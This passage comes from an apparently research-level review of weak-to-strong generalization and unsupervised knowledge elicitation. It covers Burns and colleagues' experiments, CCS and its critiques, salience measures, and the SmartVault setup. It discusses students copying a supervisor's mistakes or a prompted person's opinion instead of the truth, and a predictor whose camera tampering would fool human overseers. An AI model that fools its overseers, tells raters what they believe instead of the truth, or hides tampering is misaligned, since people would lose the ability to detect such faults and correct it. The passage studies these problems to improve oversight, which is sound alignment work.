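### From small models to human supervisors

Burns and colleagues warn that human mistakes may be easier to copy than a small model's. If so, inverse scaling could disappear or even reverse when the supervisor is human. Some evidence from image recognition points in that direction. According to earlier work cited by Goel and colleagues, classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like those of humans.

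The right answers may also have been unusually easy to find, because simple science questions like those in the test sets almost certainly appeared somewhere in the pretraining data. A superhuman model may have learned things that nobody has written down. Burns and colleagues tested this concern with image models that had never seen a category label in pretraining. AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, supplied the weak labels for probes on two stronger models. The probes reached 60.7% and 64.2%, against ceilings of 63.7% and 74.9%, for PGRs of 0.58 and 0.42.

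Those students therefore improved on their supervisor without having seen the answers in pretraining. But AlexNet is a small model, so the experiment provides little evidence about how readily a student would copy a person. Burns and colleagues suggest a more direct test for future work, in which third-grade children would supervise the strongest available models.

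## Which kinds of mistakes are copied

How readily a student would copy a human supervisor depends on the kinds of mistakes people make, and two supervisors with the same error rate can make very different mistakes. Burns and colleagues studied this with artificial labels, so they could change which items the supervisor got wrong without changing its accuracy.

### Mistakes the student can simulate

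They began with a case in which the student could reproduce its supervisor exactly. They ran science questions from the SciQ dataset through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its activations, a list of numbers for each question. Each supervisor was a linear probe trained on true labels using only the first k numbers in the list. The student was a probe that could use all of them, so it could copy the supervisor by using the same weights on the first k numbers and zero on the rest. The researchers trained the supervisors on 10,000 questions, then had them label another 13,000 for the student.

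These students improved little on their supervisors. They agreed with their supervisors far more often than the supervisors were right, so the students were copying mistakes. Agreement was still below 100%, which Burns and colleagues attribute to limited data and light regularization.

The researchers then flipped true labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as the earlier supervisors. Random flips can't be predicted from the questions, and students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels.

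In a third version, they randomly flipped some of the labels from the supervisor with 300 features. The student filtered out this noise but kept the supervisor's systematic mistakes, so it ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips.

With this mixture, a student can also have a positive PGR without correcting any systematic mistakes. Suppose a supervisor is 80% accurate and random slips then reverse 10% of its labels, leaving 74% correct. A student that removes only the slips scores 80%. If the ceiling is 90%, its PGR is (80 − 74)/(90 − 74), or about 0.38. Human labels contain slips too, so a student that outperforms its raters may only have averaged out their slips.

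In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues put the supervisor's answer in the prompt. To every item, they added a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", choosing "correct" or "incorrect" to match the weak label. Average PGR with plain finetuning was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. The added sentence made the weak labels easier for the student to predict but didn't change them, so neither the number of mistakes nor their distribution can explain the drop. The wording may also have contributed, since it presents the label as someone's opinion and invites agreement. No ordinary student sees its supervisor's answer in the prompt, so the result is best treated as a limiting case.

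### Six sets of labels with the same accuracy

Burns and colleagues next built several sets of labels for each of several language datasets. One set came from a small model, as in their main experiments. They made the others by flipping enough of the true labels to match the small model's error rate. The right-hand column below follows from how they chose which labels to flip.

| Set of labels | Items with a wrong label | What would predict the mistakes |
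|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | those the small model gets wrong | whatever misleads the small model |
| Random | a random selection | nothing |
| Longest prompt | the longest items | length |
| Shortest prompt | the shortest items | length |
| Strong model unconfident | those on which the ceiling model is least sure | the strong model's own uncertainty |
| Strong model confidently correct | those the ceiling model is surest of and gets right | the strong model's own certainty |

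PGR varied enormously between the sets, even though their labels were equally accurate. Students trained on a small model's labels often improved early and then overfitted, as in the main experiments. They overfitted much faster when the longest items had the wrong labels. When labels were flipped at random, generalization often kept improving throughout training, because the students learned the correct pattern without learning the flips.

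These results support Burns and colleagues' conjecture that if two strong models are equally good at a task, the one better at imitating the supervisor will generalize worse after plain finetuning.

The length-based labels are an odd kind of mistake because, to predict them, a student has to work out the right answer to a long item and then reverse it. If a supervisor is wrong out of ignorance, a student might predict its labels without working out the right answer. The experiment shows that students quickly learn easily recognized mistakes, but it doesn't show how they would treat mistakes that come from ignorance. Burns and colleagues add that random flips, which are easy to generalize from, are also very unlike the human errors that matter in the end.

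### When copying a mistake costs the student elsewhere

A student can correct even a predictable mistake if copying it would mean getting other items wrong. Suppose 100 reviews come in 20 groups of five close paraphrases, and the supervisor mislabels ten of the reviews. The student gives all five reviews in a group the same answer.

If the ten mistakes fall in ten different groups, a student that copies one of them will disagree with the four correct labels in that group, so it fits the labels best by answering all 100 reviews correctly. If the ten mistakes fill two whole groups, the student can copy all of them and match every label. The supervisor is 90% accurate in both cases, but the student is 100% accurate in the first and 90% accurate in the second.

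Lang and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. They consider the items of one class, such as the positive reviews, and use a number c, called the expansion, to measure how closely the mislabeled items are tied to the correctly labeled ones. Suppose the student gets a share s of the correctly labeled items right. Then at least a share c × s of the mislabeled items must have a close neighbor among them. (The condition applies only when s is large enough.) For a student that always gives neighbors the same answer and fits the labels reasonably well,

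student's error ≤ student's disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 3c/2),

where α is the share of the class that the supervisor mislabels. Without the expansion condition, the last term would be just α, and the bound could never guarantee that the student beats its supervisor. When c is above 2/3, the last term is negative. A more general version of the theorem covers students that usually, but not always, treat neighbors alike.

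The researchers tested the theorem on movie reviews labeled by their rule about "incredible" and "horrible". When both words appeared, the more frequent one decided the label. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents the meaning of sentences. They used language models to paraphrase reviews to find neighbors, and they estimated c by searching for the worst case across many training runs.

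| True class | Mislabeled by the rule | Expansion c | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive reviews | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones. The student's errors are the worst of five runs, and the bounds come from a slightly tighter version of the formula. The difference between the classes is what one would expect from the theorem, but the comparison covers only two classes, and the positive reviews also had three times as many wrong labels. The search for the worst case was also heuristic, so the true expansion could be lower than estimated.

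### Errors the student cannot express

In the linear setting that Li and Cai analyze, a student inherits only Pe, the part of the supervisor's error e that it can express. Let Qe be the rest of the error, and let A be the average square of whatever part of the truth the student can't express. Then the average squared errors are

supervisor: ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

student: ‖Pe‖² + A,

so the student's gain is ‖Qe‖² − A. The inherited part, ‖Pe‖², cancels out.

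You can't tell from the labels alone whether the gain is positive. In one of Li and Cai's examples, each input consists of three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each counted as +1 or −1. The student can use only u and z. The supervisor's label is always 2u + z + v, and the student learns 2u + z from it.

| The truth | Supervisor's average squared error | Student's average squared error | Gain |
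|---|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| −u/2 − v | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |

The inputs, labels and trained student are identical in both rows, so someone without any true labels could not tell whether training had helped, no matter how many more weak labels they collected. But a few true labels may be enough to choose between supervisors. Li and Cai prove that the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how noisy the true labels are, not on the size of the student's representation.

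Li and Cai also simulated a set of supervisors and compared each one's accuracy with its value to the student. The rank correlation was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors behave this way.

### Noise and blind spots

Even if a student can represent a supervisor's mistake, it may not have learned it by the time training stops. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyze how this depends on the length of training in *What Makes a Strong Model?* In their setup, a linear supervisor learns from noisy true labels, then labels new items for a linear student whose weights start at zero. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns some patterns in the data faster than others. In this setting, it learns fastest along the directions in which the student's features vary most.

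Wu and colleagues divide these directions into those the student has learned by the end of training and the rest. The contribution of the supervisor's training noise to the student's error is at most

(noise in the learned directions) + 4δ² × (noise in the other directions),

where δ is a number below 1/2 that sets the dividing line. If the noise amounts to 2 in the learned directions and 8 in the others, and δ is 0.1, the student inherits at most 2 + 0.04 × 8 = 2.32 out of 10. Choosing a smaller δ shrinks the second term but counts more directions as learned. Training for longer also brings more directions into the learned group, where the student inherits the noise in full.

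The student therefore does best if training stops partway, and in simulations its accuracy did peak before training ended. Stopping at the peak helped most when the truth involved only a few directions. Wu and colleagues also trained a stronger image model to estimate ages from photographs of faces, using a weaker model's estimates as labels. The student's weights were concentrated in a few directions, which supports an assumption of the theory but does not measure how much of the supervisor's error the student inherited.

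Noise is only one source of a supervisor's error. The supervisor may also have a blind spot, meaning that its features leave out something that matters for the task. If the student could represent what is missing, training on weak labels leaves it worse than training on true labels would, even with unlimited data. The extra error is

½‖the part of the truth the student can represent but the supervisor can't‖².

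*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* compares supervisors in ridge regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty on large weights. A supervisor whose penalty is too small fits the noise in its own training data, and a student with a suitable penalty can often do better by smoothing out that noise. If the supervisor's penalty is too large, it shrinks real effects towards zero, and a student trained the same way can never beat it because the student can't recover effects that the labels understate.

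Both results concern students that learned only from the labels. A pretrained student may already represent what its supervisor misses. One network in the same work did, because it had learned a difficult feature before it was trained on any weak labels.

### Misleading correlations

Cows usually appear in photographs with grass and camels with sand, so a weak image model may rely partly on the background. Its mistakes then concentrate in a minority group of images, such as cows in deserts. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* studies when a student corrects such mistakes.

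The theory again uses linear regression. Let a be the minority group's share of the data on which the supervisor learned the task, u its share of the items the supervisor labels for the student, and t its share of the test items. In the simplest case, the student has plenty of labels and represents the groups in a completely different way from the supervisor. Apart from a common factor, the errors are then

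supervisor: p + m(t − a)²

student: 1 + m(u − a)²,

where p, which is at least 2, measures the complexity of the supervisor's group features, and m measures how far apart it places the two groups.

If the student's items have the same mix of groups as the supervisor's training data, u equals a and the student always has a lower error than the supervisor. If the mixes differ, its error can be higher. For example, with a = 0.4, u = 0.1, t = 0.5 and p = 2, the supervisor's error is 2 + 0.01m and the student's is 1 + 0.09m, so the student does worse when m exceeds 12.5. The supervisor is like a fitted line, which is most reliable near the average of the data it was fitted to. A student that can't represent the supervisor's group features learns the supervisor's behavior at the average of the student's own data, and it picks up more error the further that average is from the supervisor's.

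The researchers used pairs of pretrained image models, training only the final classification layer of each, on four datasets with misleading correlations, such as between a bird's species and its background. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, the student's gain over it grew as the student's own items became more balanced. A student whose supervisor had learned from skewed data still beat it when the student's items were equally skewed, but the gain shrank as those items became more balanced.

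The second finding is surprising, since balancing a dataset is a standard way to reduce bias. But the supervisor labels the added minority items too, and those are the ones it tends to get wrong. The formula gives the same pattern. With a = 0.05, t = 0.5 and p = 2, the student's advantage is 1 + 0.2025m if its items are equally skewed, but only 1 if they are balanced. (These figures describe the gain over the supervisor, so they don't mean that balanced items lower the student's accuracy.)

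Retraining the student on the items it was most confident about, with a loss less sensitive to wrong labels, improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When only the supervisor's data was skewed, the confident items included fewer from the minority group, so selecting them brought the mix of groups in the student's training data closer to the supervisor's.

### Human mistakes

The supervisors in all these experiments were models, word rules or formulas. The experiments measured how students respond to random flips, flips based on length, small models' mistakes and misleading backgrounds. They did not measure how closely human raters' mistakes resemble any of these, so applying the results to people is an inference.

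Slips, such as clicking the wrong button, are probably the closest to random flips, and a student with enough labels should average them out. Mistakes from fatigue may be less random. A tired rater may skim long answers, which would make mistakes partly predictable from length, as in the longest-prompt labels. Those labels were wrong on all the longest items, whereas skimming might only raise the error rate on long answers from 5% to 20%. Most labels on long answers would then still be right, and the student's most likely answer could stay correct.

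Shared misconceptions look much more dangerous. Raters who believe a false medical claim will probably mark it correct however it is worded, so its paraphrases will have the wrong label too. The same thing happened with the two groups of reviews that the supervisor mislabeled completely. Training doesn't penalize the student for copying such a mistake. Any correction has to come from what the student learned in pretraining, but the pretraining data probably also included the misconception many times, and the student probably learned who tends to believe it.

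A fault that no rater notices, such as one that appears only when two users save a file at once, resembles a blind spot. A student with no other source of information would learn to ignore it. A pretrained student might still recognize the fault, but training on the labels would not teach it to report the fault.

Mistakes may also cluster on difficult items. Developers could then train only on easy items that people label reliably. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, using correct solutions so that there were no mistakes to copy. Models trained on easy puzzles often improved on somewhat harder ones. On the hardest puzzles, where people most need help, they still did only about as well as before finetuning, or slightly worse.

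It is harder to predict whether a student will copy a preference for confident prose. Suppose raters accept a false claim when it is stated firmly but reject it when it is hedged. If the student treats the two versions alike, it gets conflicting labels, and if most of those labels were right, it would correct the mistake, as in Lang and colleagues' theorem. But a student that distinguishes them could copy the preference without getting anything else wrong. Language models can easily tell the two styles apart, and a bias this simple takes few bits to learn. Whether finetuning teaches the student to judge answers by tone or by truth then depends on which the pretrained model makes easier to use.

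## Which concept the pretrained model makes easiest to pick up

A pretrained student already represents many properties of a text, such as its tone, length, topic and perhaps whether it is correct. Finetuning strengthens whichever of these help predict the labels. Burns and colleagues hope weak-to-strong learning can work this way because a model that can write complicated code should also represent whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor would then only have to bring out what the model already represents, rather than teach it the task.

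The same reasoning can support the opposite conclusion. A model trained on a large amount of human writing should also represent what people tend to believe, and human labels fit that concept at least as well as they fit the truth. The outcome then depends on salience, meaning how easily training, prompting or probing picks up a concept the model already represents.

### How a head start affects training

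An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a student represents only two things about each yes-or-no item, the true answer b and the supervisor's answer a, each coded as +1 or −1. It represents the truth with strength s and the supervisor's answer with strength k, so its two features are sb and ka. Gradient descent on squared loss gives each feature a weight, starting from zero, and the labels are the supervisor's answers. After the first small step, the student's output is proportional to

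k²a + (1 − 2e)s²b,

where e is the supervisor's error rate. The strengths are squared because a stronger feature gains weight faster and also has more effect for a given weight.

On an item that the supervisor gets wrong, a and b have opposite signs, so the student gives the true answer if (1 − 2e)s² is larger than k². With 10% of the labels wrong, the truth needs to be only about 12% stronger than the supervisor's answer. But the weights that fit the labels best use only the supervisor's answer, so with enough training this student loses the advantage and copies every one of the supervisor's mistakes.

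If the labels contain no mistakes, a and b are the same on every training item, and training ends with the output

(k²a + s²b) / (k² + s²).

On a new item where the truth and the supervisor's answer differ, the student gives whichever answer it represents more strongly. Real students represent far more than two concepts, and finetuning a whole network changes the features as well as the weights. But the example suggests that salience matters most when training is short or the labels contain few mistakes.

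### Four ways to measure salience

The strengths s and k are easy to define in an invented student but hard to define in a real one. Burns and colleagues list finding a good definition of salience as an open problem. Researchers have used at least four measures of it.

| Measure | A concept is salient if | What else affects the result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting accuracy | the model answers correctly when asked, with few or no examples | the wording of the prompt, and similar questions in the pretraining data |
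| Linear probe accuracy | a linear probe can learn to read it from the activations | the layer, and the number of labels |
| Variance explained | it accounts for much of the variation in the activations | the mix of items |
| Training needed | a few examples are enough to find it | the method, and the choice of examples |

Prompting and probing often give different results. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), the model GPT-J answered 56.0% of questions correctly when prompted, averaged over ten datasets, while a linear classifier trained on its activations with true labels reached 78.1%. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) note in *Cognitive Dissonance* that such gaps have led some researchers to conclude that language models "lie", and ask whether the gaps could have other causes. Some of the probe's advantage may come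 from learning the task, since the probe was trained on labels and the prompted model was not.

Burns and colleagues compared prompting with finetuning on seven of their language tasks, using true labels. Prompting did poorly at most model sizes, but for the largest models, a prompt with five worked examples was competitive with finetuning on many tasks. Linear probes, tested on a subset of the language tasks, still fell well short of finetuning. So a model may be able to answer a question even though no single direction in its final activations contains the answer. The researchers suspect that similar questions in the pretraining data help prompting more than they help finetuning.

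Probe accuracy can also be the same for two concepts that account for very different shares of the variance. If the student in the invented example represents the supervisor's answer with strength 3 and the truth with strength 1, and the two are unrelated across the items, the supervisor's answer accounts for 90% of the variance. A probe trained on the true labels and a probe trained on the supervisor's labels could still both reach 100% accuracy, though early training would strongly favor the supervisor's answer. High accuracy from a truth probe is therefore evidence that the student could report the truth, but weak evidence that training on the supervisor's labels would make it do so.

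Variance has its own weakness, since it depends on the dataset as well as the model. If half the statements in a dataset are true, the variance from truth is at its maximum. If 99% are true, it is about 25 times smaller, although the model represents each statement exactly as before.

### Making a task more salient

In the probe experiments by Burns and colleagues, finetuning on weak labels made the right answers easier to read from the student's activations. They connect this to an earlier finding about misleading correlations, that finetuning on biased labels can make a model's outputs very biased even though a linear probe can still recover the intended concept from its activations surprisingly well. They suggest first finetuning on weak labels to make the concept more linear, then extracting it with a simpler method based on probes.

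The researchers trained the probes on true labels, which developers would not have for the hard items. The probes also measured the salience of only one of the two competing concepts, the truth. Finetuning on weak labels may have made the supervisor's answers easier to read as well, perhaps more so than the truth. One could test this by training a second set of probes to predict the supervisor's answers and comparing the two sets on items where the supervisor is wrong.

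Developers can also try to raise salience before they use any weak labels. Earlier researchers had found that a language model trained to predict the text of online reviews learns to represent their sentiment clearly, even without sentiment labels. Burns and colleagues applied this idea to reward modeling in a step they call generative finetuning. They took the conversations and replies from their preference data, discarded the human preferences, and finetuned the student to predict the text before training it on weak labels.

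Generative finetuning also improved the ceiling model, so they applied it to that model too before calculating PGR. PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points. When they also stopped training at the best point, judged by true labels, PGR reached about 30–40%, comparable to their results on language tasks and chess.

The text included the replies that raters had ranked worst, so in principle it did not reveal which replies people preferred. But the student may have learned what a good reply looks like from the replies written by humans or stronger models. The result fits the salience explanation but does not test it directly, because the experiment compared PGR before and after the extra step rather than how strongly the student represented reply quality.

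### Searching for truth without labels

If truth is salient enough, it might be possible to find it in a model's activations without labels, and then a supervisor's mistakes couldn't affect the result. Burns, Ye and colleagues tried this with a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The researchers turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They run both texts through the model and record the activations. The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is that one comes from texts ending in "Yes" and the other from texts ending in "No". They remove this difference by subtracting each set's average from every activation in that set.

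They then train a linear probe that assigns each text a probability of being true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, the loss for the pair is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this by answering 0.5 every time, so the other term penalizes it unless one probability is close to zero. Answering 0.5 to both texts gives a loss of 0.25. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give no loss.

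Probabilities of 0 and 1 also give no loss, so the loss can't be used to tell a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. In their evaluation, the researchers used whichever reading was more accurate.

CCS reached an average accuracy of 71.2% across ten datasets and five models. Prompting reached 67.2%, after an adjustment that made both answers equally common, and a probe trained on true labels reached 83.7%. CCS often worked with very few contrast pairs, and sometimes with only one, though results varied a lot between datasets. A simpler method reached 70.1%. It subtracts the activations for one text in each pair from those for the other, then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which these differences vary most. Burns, Ye and colleagues conclude that truth may be a salient feature, judging by both how much the activations vary with it and how little data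 is needed to find it.

A CCS probe trained on one kind of task often worked on others. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. This makes it unlikely that the probes had only learned quirks of their training datasets, such as which label was usually correct.

The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions that had wrong answers. This made little difference to most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. On the same model, CCS stayed accurate, at 83.8%, with activations from the encoder, the part that reads the input. With activations from the decoder, the part that produces the answer, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. The unusual format may have caused the drop, because the models behaved similarly when the questions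 at the start had correct answers. The results therefore don't show that the model kept the right answer internally while it imitated the wrong ones in the prompt.

### How many features behave like truth?

People could answer the questions in these datasets, so a feature for "true" and a feature for "what a person would say" would have produced nearly the same scores. The success of CCS therefore doesn't show which feature it found.

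Collin Burns, lead author on both the CCS work and the weak-to-strong experiments, has acknowledged this problem but argued that it is manageable. He thinks few features are as logically consistent as truth. When a model reads an ordinary question, representing what is true and what people would think may be useful, but representing what one particular celebrity would think rarely is. If researchers could list all the features that behave like truth, they would need little further information to choose the right one, such as one bit for two candidates or three bits for eight.

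He suggests that questions too hard for people could supply that information. A feature for human opinion should give probabilities close to 50% on them, while a feature for the model's own beliefs should give probabilities near 0% or 100%. This only works if people recognize that a question is too hard. If someone tampers with the SmartVault undetectably, a person who sees the footage would be confident that the diamond is there, so an accurate feature for human opinion would also give a probability near 100%.

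Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, attack the argument at an earlier point. They prove that the CCS loss does not favor truth at all. Take any way of assigning 1 or 0 to questions, and call it h. It could be 1 for questions with an even number of letters. A probe that outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text has the loss

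[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0.

Ten questions have 1,024 such assignments, and all of them achieve the lowest possible loss. A second theorem covers probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1. If the loss treats high and low probabilities symmetrically, reversing any probe's probabilities on any set of questions flips its answers to those questions without changing the loss.

The proofs show only that such probes exist as functions. Training may not find them, and a linear probe on real activations may not be able to express them, since an arbitrary assignment may not correspond to any direction in the activations. The model's representation and the inductive bias of the training therefore rule out most of the 1,024 possibilities, and requiring logical consistency adds very little. In line with this, Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA gave the same answers more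 often than their accuracies alone would predict, even though PCA ignores consistency.

Farquhar and colleagues also doubt that truth-like features are few. They argue that representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people would help a model predict internet text. These beliefs can be consistent, so adding logical tests to the loss might not exclude them. The disagreement is partly about when a model represents such beliefs. Burns's argument concerns features that the model represents on every question, and a model could be able to simulate hundreds of people while representing only a few of their opinions at a time. But the problem would remain if the supervisor's opinion were among those few, as it might well be after finetuning on the supervisor's labels.

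### A character's opinion in place of the answer

Farquhar and colleagues then tested which features the methods find in practice. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether movie reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS, PCA and a clustering method had all classified the reviews well without the added words. With them, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA and clustering instead reliably separated prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed", as did many of the CCS probes.

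In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on movie reviews whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion of each review, which was chosen at random. The unsupervised methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive. With another model, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the effect was similarly clear only when the prompt stated the opinion several times.

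A supervised probe still worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answer, but it was no longer the easiest feature to find. The reviews' sentiment was as salient as before in terms of probe accuracy, but Alice's opinion now accounted for more of the variance.

It's less certain that the methods found a representation of what Alice believes. Each prompt contained her verdict, "positive" or "negative", and ended with one of the same two words. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a simpler feature, which only registers whether the last word matches her verdict, would give exactly the same results.

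Ordinary changes to the prompt's wording also affected the methods' results. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, results with Chinchilla improved when the prompt asked for literal answers that avoid popular myths. If the methods were detecting what the model knows, this instruction should not have mattered. Without true labels, a developer would not know which wording to trust.

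CCS subtracts averages to remove the difference between "Yes" and "No", but the most salient remaining feature may still be something other than knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses this problem by first clustering the contrast pairs, so that prompts with the same distracting feature are grouped together, and then subtracting a separate average for each cluster. This can help only if the clusters correspond to the distracting feature and not to the truth.

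### Salient distractions in math and politics

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on tasks where some other feature competes with the truth. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with no training beyond pretraining, and compared several approaches:

- Prompting without examples, or with examples that the model had labeled itself over several rounds. This is a cheaper relative of internal coherence maximization, which searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another.
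- Probes trained without labels, by CCS or PCA.
- Probes trained with true labels on an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, in the hope that they would also work on a hard one.
- Combinations of these, including ensembles that add up the scores of many probes.

Each test item was a grade-school math problem from GSM8K with two solutions, one correct and one incorrect. The researchers added a feature to one of the two solutions, chosen at random, so the feature carried no information about which was right.

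| Added feature | How the researchers added it | Accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | the prompt reports that a professor gave the same answer | more than 10 points lower |
| Punctuation | the solution has extra exclamation points, question marks and periods | within 5 points of the original |
| Tense | the solution uses the past or future tense | within 2 points of the original |

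Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer did the most harm because it is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. This is plausible, but they infer the salience from the harm, so the experiment can't confirm that one caused the other. Testing this would require ranking the features by an independent measure, such as variance explained, and checking whether the ranking predicts the drops. The professor's answer might also differ because a professor's opinion, unlike extra exclamation points, is normally some evidence about a math problem and could help a model that is uncertain of the solution.

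Cluster-norm brought no appreciable improvement over the original normalization when the researchers used it with CCS and PCA on the problems with a professor.

Another test used LIAR, a collection of political statements with a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than correctness, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers still matched political leaning better for every method except ensembles of PCA probes.

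A model of this size may not know whether a particular political claim is accurate, so low accuracy on LIAR would not be surprising by itself. But a model that doesn't know would be expected to guess, and this one consistently answered according to a different concept from the one in the question. A developer without labels could easily mistake that consistency for knowledge.

The companion post *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) notes that the PCA ensembles did not help on comments from a news site. Nearly all methods there tracked whether a comment was toxic at least about as well as whether it was sexually explicit, even when the prompt asked about explicitness. The exception was prompting with the model's own labels. But when the researchers mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, that method marked all the liberal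 opinions as correct.

The paper's second challenge is that most real datasets are unbalanced. A developer looking for malicious commands may have almost only harmless examples. The researchers scored each method on how well it ranked safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones, with 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method scored above 0.75 except the probe trained on number comparisons, which doesn't use those sequences. That probe scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 with the smaller one.

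On math problems, CCS and PCA did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct, as expected if there is no variation in truth to find. Training sets with only incorrect solutions also have no such variation, but with them the methods did about as well as with balanced data, or better. The researchers describe this result as surprising.

All these methods work without labels for the task itself. Canavan and colleagues did not test finetuning on weak labels, which gives a student more guidance about the intended concept. Because punctuation, tense and political leaning don't predict labels that are right most of the time, such labels would discourage the student from learning those features, but not from learning the supervisor's own opinion. When Burns and colleagues put the weak label in the prompt as someone's opinion, the students copied it almost perfectly.

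### Representing what someone else believes

Alice and the professor both stated their answers in the prompt. A rater usually doesn't, so a student can copy a rater only by working out what the rater would say. Farquhar and colleagues came closer to this in an experiment where Alice's opinion was only implied. The task was to name the topic of a short text. In the prompt's examples, Alice gave the right topic except when the text was about a company. She always got those wrong, and the prompt explained that she dislikes capitalism. Alice gave no answer for the last text.

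When the text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would give. The rest gave the right topic, though they differed from the others only in their random starting weights. On other topics, nearly all the probes were accurate. PCA and clustering mostly gave the right topic even for companies, but when plotted, the activations formed separate groups by topic choice and by whether the text was about a company.

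A probe could therefore recover either the truth or Alice's answer from the same activations, as one would expect if the model represents the two separately. This is better evidence than the movie reviews provide, because the probe could not succeed by matching two words. But it does not show that the model represents Alice's answer as something she believes. The prompt was a list of her answers, so the model's best guess at the next word was also her answer. The probes may have picked up only what the model was about to output, and the model may have no separate representation of what Alice thinks.

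The professor's answer in the 2026 math problems doesn't settle the matter either. The prompt gave it as a number that also appeared in one of the solutions, so a model could detect the agreement by comparing the numbers.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four conditions for calling a representation in a model a belief. Roughly, it should usually be right (accuracy), respect logical relations between statements (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity) and affect what the model does (use). For a representation of someone else's beliefs, accuracy would have to mean matching what that person thinks, even where the person is wrong. A probe for Alice's opinion should then also work on new subjects and phrasings, and changing the activations along the probe's direction should change what the model predicts she will say without changing the model's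 own answer.

Probes for a model's own beliefs have had trouble with much simpler tests. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested CCS and a method that trains probes on labeled true and false statements, and both failed to generalize in what they call very basic ways. They argue that such methods are unlikely to succeed even if language models have beliefs. Researchers have since trained models to give wrong answers in marked contexts, which gives them more control over where the truth and another answer differ.

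These experiments show that an opinion in the prompt can be easier to pick up than the right answer, even when the model represents both. They provide much less evidence about a supervisor whose opinions don't appear in the input. To pick up those opinions, a student has to compute what the supervisor would say about each item, rather than just compare two words or two numbers. How accessible the result is will depend partly on how much computation this takes compared with finding the true answer.

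## What it costs to report the truth and to simulate an overseer

Predicting a supervisor takes computation, but so does reporting the truth, because the student has to translate its internal representations into an answer in the supervisor's terms. When both functions fit the labels equally well, the amount of computation each requires may decide which one the student learns. Theorists have mostly considered two kinds of inductive bias: a preference for functions with short descriptions (simplicity) and a preference for functions that need little computation (speed).

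Simplicity and speed can favor different functions. Consider programs that decide whether a number below a million is prime. A penalty on length selects a program that tries every divisor up to 1,000, which takes a few lines of code but up to about a thousand divisions. A penalty on computation selects a program that contains a table with one bit for each number, which takes a million bits to store but gives the answer in a single step.

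Reporting the truth may, like the table, need a long description, because it must specify how the student's concepts relate to human ones, but run quickly, because the student has already worked out what is happening. Predicting the supervisor may need only a short description if the student already contains a model of people, but run slowly because it repeats the supervisor's reasoning on every item. Either comparison can also be reversed, depending on how differently the student and the supervisor represent the world.

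### The Bayes net test case

A Bayes net consists of variables, called nodes, with arrows from each node to the nodes that depend on it. For every node, it specifies the probability of each value given the values of the nodes that point to it. Inference means fixing the values of the observed nodes and computing the probabilities of the other nodes' values.

Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor guarding the diamond in the SmartVault uses a net with nodes for the first part of the video, the planned actions and the second part of the video. Many other nodes lie between these and could represent anything from the voltage on a wire to the position of the diamond. The predictor takes the first part of the video and the actions as given, infers the rest, including the nodes that represent tampering with the camera, and outputs the second part of the video.

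The people who label the data have their own net. They see the actions and both parts of the video, infer the values of their nodes, and answer from the nodes that bear on the question. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* expresses this for an ideal person as

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

Here q is the question, ω is what the person observes, s is a possible history of the world, and O(s) is what the person would observe if s had happened. The person discards every history for which O(s) differs from ω, weights the rest by their probability in the person's own model, and uses the result to answer q.

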